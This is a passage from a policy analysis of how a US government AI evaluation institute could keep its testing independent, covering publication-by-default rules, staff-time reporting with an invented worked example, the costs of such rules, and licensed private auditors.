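| Separate teams and data | No difference | Detects it through recorded transfers |
| Publication by default | Prevents or delays it, if the rule is in statute | No difference |
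| Limits in developer agreements | No difference | No difference |
| Fixed term for the director | May delay it | No difference |
| Outside review | Exposes it, perhaps years later | Detects it, if reviewers see time records |

Publication by default would have protected independence the most. If a statute had required it, White House officials would have had to persuade Congress to change the law or give a reason for withholding each report. They could have abused the exemption for secret material, but a congressional committee could have counted the withheld reports and asked about them. If the rule had been only an internal NIST policy, it would probably have failed at once.

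The AI Security and Innovation Act would probably have made no difference, because it leaves decisions about publication to the director. A director who wanted to resist the White House could have pointed out that the law gave him the decision. But he would have had no protection against dismissal, and the White House had removed Collin Burns two months earlier. A fixed term would have made it safer for a director to resist, but it would not have ensured that he wanted to.

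Publishing the instruction would have shown the reasons for the halt and how long officials meant it to last. But exposure alone wouldn't have been enough, since the halt continued despite press reports and Senator Budd's objection. Exposure works better when somebody can act on it, and from January the Democratic majorities can subpoena the instruction and the withheld reports without passing a new law. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

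Agreements with developers could also help by letting them publish the institute's findings about their models. Some results would then stay public during a halt, though developers would presumably choose the favorable ones.

### When staff time moves and nobody censors anything

The invented numbers below show how a large change can go unnoticed. Suppose an institute has 30 evaluators, who provide 360 months of work a year.

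| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Months on the institute's own studies | 240 | 140 |
| Months on security agencies' requests | 60 | 160 |
| Months on training and administration | 60 | 60 |
| Own studies postponed or cancelled | 2 | 9 |
| Public reports | 12 | 12 |

Security requests grow from 17% to 44% of staff time, but the institute still produces 12 public reports by cutting the work on each from 20 months to just under 12. An outsider who counted the reports wouldn't notice the change. A rule requiring publication by default wouldn't help, because the staff already publish everything they write.

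To make the change visible, an institute would have to publish its staff time broken down by who asked for the work, the number of requests it received and refused, and the studies it postponed, with reasons. It would also have to report separately on staff loaned to other agencies, computing time, and days of access to unreleased models. Computing time and model access need separate reporting because a security request could take up the first two weeks with a new model while using very few people.

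An institute should publish the percentages of its spending that go to civilian and security work, as well as the totals. The multitask model suggests that a growing institute's civilian total can look healthy even if nearly all the new money goes to security work.

Publishing these numbers need not reveal secrets. NIST has already published a count of CAISI's evaluations, including unpublished ones, without disclosing the results. Counts for very small categories could be more sensitive, since a sudden rise in work on one kind of weapon might show what an agency was worried about. An institute could combine such categories or publish their counts a year late.

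Shared work is harder to count. A practice network built for the NSA might later lead to a public paper, and a manager who wanted to hide a security task could label it as safety research. Shared work should have its own line, and reviewers with security clearances could compare a sample of time records with the original requests. Separate teams would make this easier, though staff could still help the other team informally.

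The committee's bill already requires a yearly report to Congress on the institute's budget, priorities and consultations with other agencies. Lawmakers could add a line requiring the report to break down staff time by the agency that requested the work. They would still have to decide how much security work was too much. A year spent mostly on cyber defence after Mythos might have been reasonable, and ministers would only have to explain the choice once the figures were reported.

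### What the rules would cost

Taking a week to approve a written request would use almost a quarter of the 30 days that the June executive order allows the government with a new model. An institute could let urgent work start immediately and require the written request within a few days, though security agencies might then call most of their work urgent.

Separate teams are expensive for an institute as small as CAISSI, and it could hardly give each one its own specialist in every subject. The Federation of American Scientists proposes 80 to 150 technical staff, with 25% to 35% of the institute's workforce in security operations, which could mean 20 to about 50 people. The plan would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, including a highly secure computing facility cut off from other networks. Even the lower sum is more than 15 times the institute's regular yearly budget.

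Security agencies might also lend fewer experts and share less intelligence if they had to put their requests in writing and let outsiders read them. The loss would matter most for tests of nuclear and chemical knowledge, where the institute depends heavily on secrets that other agencies hold. Giving the reviewers security clearances would reduce the agencies' worry but not remove it, because any additional reader could leak information.

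Publication by default could similarly put off developers, who now receive their results in confidence. The British institute publishes unwelcome findings about American models and still gets access to new ones, which suggests that developers would accept a good deal of openness. But a British report has no legal force in the United States. Companies might be more cautious about an institute in the Commerce Department, especially under the FRONTIER Act, which according to BillTrack50 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

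### Evaluators outside government

Private evaluators could keep some testing away from both security agencies and the White House. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the institute. These auditors would check whether the developer followed the law and whether its safety plans adequately addressed catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar system.

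The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations can move faster than a federal regulator and use the same technology as the companies they examine. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, adds that competing auditors can improve their methods and that the government can revoke the licence of an auditor whose work fails in practice. An order to the institute's staff to stop testing wouldn't automatically stop the auditors.

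The draft would also require the director to publish periodic summaries of the auditors' findings, so an order like the one of June 2026 would conflict with the law. There is no such duty to publish the institute's own evaluations. But the director could remove whatever he thought necessary from the summaries to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety. Officials could use that power to remove the substance of the summaries and still publish them.

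The auditors would depend on developers for money as well as access. A developer that hires its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one, and the auditor may go easy on the developer to get the contract renewed. The draft requires the institute to write rules on conflicts of interest. Another proposal on the website of the Federation of American Scientists would have a neutral clearinghouse assign the auditors, which would address the problem more directly because developers couldn't choose their own.

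Private auditors would also leave out much of what a public institute can study. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed causes such as help with weapons or loss of control. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. An auditor following this definition would have no duty to assess a lawful military use of a model or to study how chatbots affect lonely people.

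An evaluator with independent funding could choose such subjects freely, as Vals AI did when it published its test of how models mark military targets. But without a developer's permission, such an evaluator can usually test only models that are already on sale, so its warning may come after an army has started using them. It also can't use classified knowledge unless a government agrees to share it, and the agency that grants its security clearance can revoke it.
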